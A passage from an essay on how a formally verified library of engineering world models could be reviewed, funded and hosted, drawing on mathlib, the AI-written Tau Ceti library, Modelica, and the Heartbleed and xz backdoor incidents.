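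Henson's experience is probably the better guide for a model library, because reviewers can compare a Lean definition of an elliptic curve with a textbook definition, but they can check a definition of a particular pump only against the pump and its test records.

Kim Morrison and Commelin drafted a proposal for a library called merely-true, with no human review. thequantummilkman quotes its rules in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. A program would merge anything that compiles without unproved steps or new axioms. At each new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer worked and let interested agents restore it. The main protection against bad behaviour would be that every account had an identifiable owner. Deleting broken files is an easy way to maintain a library of theorems, since an agent can prove them again, but it would be a bad rule for a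 component that supports a water company's safety case.

In Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating, people write and review the roadmaps, which specify what mathematics to formalise. AI agents write the code, and other AI agents review it for problems such as wrong or empty statements, using published rubrics written by people. The developers say AI-made definitions are untrustworthy at first, and they expect to gain trust in them by proving many theorems about them. They won't push any of this material into mathlib, though mathlib's contributors may adopt it.

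Automated review still costs money. Tau Ceti's developers expect contributors to pay for the AI that writes their code. For now the project pays for individual contributors' reviews, although the developers say they have hardly any budget for them. Later they want the organisations that contribute most to pay for everyone's reviews. They have built a system to review every request automatically but have switched it off, so people currently start the reviews themselves.

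### What a model library could copy

A model library could adopt much of mathlib's review process unchanged, including small contributions, labels by subject, a group of reviewers below the maintainers, and a program that merges a change only once the whole library compiles with it. Mathlib's limit on scope would also suit a model library. If no reviewer understands bioreactors, the library should not accept a bioreactor model, even one with flawless proofs.

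Unlike a library of mathematics, a library of world models needs reviewers to check claims about the world after the kernel has checked the proofs. Suppose an engineer submits a water demand component with a maximum draw of 8 m³ an hour. The reviewers would have to ask where the meter was, who calibrated it, whether the summer it recorded was typical and whether the town has grown since. Mathematicians can't answer those questions, so a library that covered water, epidemics and power grids would need engineers, epidemiologists and grid operators. These specialists rarely know Lean, so each component would probably need one reviewer who knows Lean and another who knows the field.

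Mathlib can accept proofs from strangers because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A model library would also rely on measurements, whose reliability depends on the people and instruments that produced them, and which could be invented. It would therefore need to know who submitted the data and preferably hold the raw readings. It would also need rules about conflicts of interest because a pump's manufacturer, for example, has the best data on the pump but also a commercial reason to report a high flow.

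Disputes would also be harder to settle than in mathematics, where people who disagree about whether a proof works can run the checker. Suppose one reviewer wants a maximum draw of 9 m³ an hour, based on three years of readings, and another wants 12, based on the width of the pipes. Both figures are defensible. Nuclear evaluators regularly face such choices and rely on expert review, stated uncertainties and occasionally a vote. The maintainers of a safety library could publish the wider range by default, but then some companies would lose guarantees they deserve. Publishing both components, with the reasons for each, would leave the choice to users who may know less than the reviewers.

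As a rough estimate, a library of 1,000 components that reviewed each one every five years would need more than four full-time reviewers. They would do 200 reviews a year at a week each, which is the pace of the BioModels curators. If each reviewer costs £100,000 a year, review alone would cost at least £430,000 a year, not counting proof repairs, user support or servers. Validation against physical equipment could cost far more.

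### Why upkeep is hard to fund

Economists call something a public good if nobody can easily be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. An open library fits this description. Suppose its upkeep costs £200,000 a year and 50 water companies each gain £20,000 a year from it. Together they gain £1 million, so the library is well worth having. But a company that paid for it alone would lose £180,000, while a company that paid nothing and let the others share the bill would keep its full £20,000, so each company has a reason to wait for others to pay.

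Charging for access would help fund shared libraries, but it would shut out independent checkers and small users. Existing arrangements instead depend on donors, members or taxpayers.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Sebastian Ullrich set up the Lean FRO in 2023 as a cross between a startup and a university laboratory, planned to run for five years. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports a $5 million gift from Simons Foundation International, among other donations, and quotes de Moura on the earlier period, when Lean was a research project: "Without this money, it would be impossible to run." The Lean FRO hired eleven people in its first year. It says the field changes too quickly for yearly plans, so its current plan covers only the six months to February 2027. After the five years it will become a nonprofit foundation.

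In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave a further $10 million. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, half went to the Lean FRO and half to mathlib, through the new Mathlib Initiative that Renaissance Philanthropy houses. Most of the work promised in the announcement is new, such as better natural-language features and wider coverage of mathematics, but the Initiative chose to put the review queue first. Donors usually prefer funding new work to funding maintenance, so it helps if recipients can decide how to spend the money.

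Modelica has lasted longer without a large donor. The Modelica Association, a nonprofit that dates from 2000, maintains the language, a free standard library of components and the FMI standard. Its income comes largely from members, and companies and universities also let their staff work on its projects. This works because car makers and software vendors need the standards every day. Similar support would be harder to arrange for epidemic models, whose main users are governments and hospitals.

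Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022, spends public money on the upkeep of widely used open-source software. By late 2024 it had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. It pays for agreed pieces of work, such as security improvements, so a library would still need somebody to apply for funding, supervise the work and maintain the library between contracts.

| Arrangement | Money | Duration | What could end it |
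|---|---|---|---|
| Lean FRO | Donations, including $5 million from Simons Foundation International and $5 million from Gerko | Five years from 2023 | The foundation that succeeds it fails to find regular income |
| Mathlib Initiative | $5 million from Gerko | First yearly plan ran from October 2025 to September 2026 | Its main donor loses interest |
| Modelica Association | Membership fees and members' staff time | Since 2000, with no planned end | Industry moves to other tools |
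| Sovereign Tech Fund | More than €23 million for about 60 projects by late 2024 | Since 2022 | A government cuts the budget |

An endowment would avoid some of these risks. At a return of 4% a year, generating the £430,000 in the earlier calculation would take almost £11 million, which is less than the £18 million that ARIA moved from machine learning to tooling. But ARIA committed that money to building the tools, and a donor who wants visible results within a few years may not want to fund an endowment.

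### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. In 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called heartbeat, in which one computer sends another a short message and its length, and the other sends the message back. The code didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker who sent a single byte and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes got back nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys.

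One of OpenSSL's developers reviewed the code that introduced the Heartbleed bug and missed it. The bug remained for two years, until researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently. The project announced it in April 2014. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus income from consulting, although companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars relied on it.

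Within weeks, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which large technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. Google and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system each made their own version of OpenSSL, which gave users a choice but divided the effort. In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation took over the Initiative's role.

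A proof could have prevented this bug, since a verifier that tracks memory would have rejected code without the check. But a library of proved components would still have the staffing problem. One overworked reviewer can approve a wrong pump rating that also stays in the library for two years, and no researcher at another company is likely to find it by reading the code.

### The xz backdoor

Most Linux systems include a compression program called xz. Someone its maintainer had learned to trust added a backdoor (a hidden way into a computer system) to the program.

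Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years as a volunteer. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him helpful changes. In 2022, other accounts, which the attackers probably controlled, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share the work. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on many Linux servers through their remote login service.

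The attackers hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. A script that activated it was in the downloadable packages but not in the public repository, where reviewers normally look. In March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor while it was still mostly confined to test versions of Linux.

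Collin took back control and released a clean version. The Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned other maintainers about similar approaches by friendly strangers. The developers of the login software also removed the need for the link through which xz had reached it. These measures did not provide Collin with a salary or another maintainer to share the work.

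An attacker on a model library would have an easier task because they would not need to hide any code. Suppose a contributor with two years of useful work submits a study that lowers the maximum draw from 12 to 8 m³ an hour. Every proof that held for 12 still holds, so the checker reports no error. Companies then buy smaller pumps, and the proofs for those pumps pass too. A reviewer could catch this only by examining the readings or asking somebody else to take new ones.

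Some defences take little effort. Two reviewers from different employers could approve every change to a measured value, especially one that makes a safety proof easier. The library could build its downloads from the public repository, so that users get what the reviewers saw. Tau Ceti tells projects to depend only on tagged versions, most of which have passed a security audit, and never on the latest unaudited code. The Lean FRO plans a command that rechecks a project with several independent kernels, which would make it harder to sneak a false theorem past the checker. Defending against a false measurement requires more people.

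The merely-true proposal requires real names, which would deter some attackers, but a patient attacker with a government's help can acquire a convincing identity.

### Candidate hosts after 2027

ARIA's programme ends at the end of 2027. In her thesis, Ammann lists the questions it is still trying to answer, which include maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors for its open-source tools. The Lean FRO's five years end in 2028, so the two organisations may be looking for long-term money at about the same time.

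FMI shows that such a handover can work. A European research project with partners from the car industry developed the first version between 2008 and 2011, and the Modelica Association took it over when the project finished. But the association already existed, and its members wanted to use the standard. ARIA's tools have few users outside the programme so far, so a host might take over a language with hardly any components written in it.

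| Host | Why it would do the work | Legal exposure | Capture and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | A public mission, and often its own need for the models | Governments usually have some protection from claims | Ministers can cut the budget or restrict access, and foreign users may not trust it |
| Foundation | Upkeep is its purpose | Light duties under EU software law, if it sells nothing | Large sponsors may steer it, and a small staff is open to the xz method |
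| Standards body | Its members want common rules | Long experience of publishing safety documents that others apply | Established firms can afford to send the most people to committees |
| Research group | Publications and grants | University lawyers may object to safety-critical use | One person often holds all the access, and may leave when a grant ends |

A library will most likely begin in a research group, but research groups are the least suited to maintaining one because universities reward new results rather than corrections to someone else's pump model. Larger institutions can also change their priorities, as EMBL-EBI did with BioModels.

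National laboratories have the best record with measured data, as nuclear libraries show. They employ people who can judge experiments, and they plan decades ahead. But outsiders can't read the reviews behind the main American nuclear library. Each laboratory also has its own field, and few have staff who understand both neutron physics and hospital care.

A library without a kernel to settle disputes would need procedures for objections and appeals, which standards bodies already have. But many of these bodies earn part of their income by selling documents, and they are slow. A committee that revises its standards every five years could not make the 12 m³ correction in time.

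Liability rules probably favour a foundation. Tau Ceti uses the Apache licence, which supplies the material without any warranty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, has a separate category for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face the fines that manufacturers do. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from December 2026, exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. It is less clear how a court would treat a model whose only fault is a wrong measurement. A foundation might also lose its exemption if it charged for certifying components, which is one of the few steady sources of income available to it.

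This suggests dividing the work between hosts. A foundation could maintain the common language, the proof tools and the servers, and perhaps share staff with the foundation that will succeed the Lean FRO. Institutions in each field would decide on the measurements and sign them, for example a nuclear laboratory for cross sections and a water industry association for pumps and demand. Each could charge its own members, who have a direct interest in the data. If the host of the pump data lost its funding, the proofs would still pass the checker even though nobody was maintaining the data, so the foundation would need a rule for that case. It could mark the affected components as unmaintained and, once their last inspection was too old, suspend the guarantees that depend on them.
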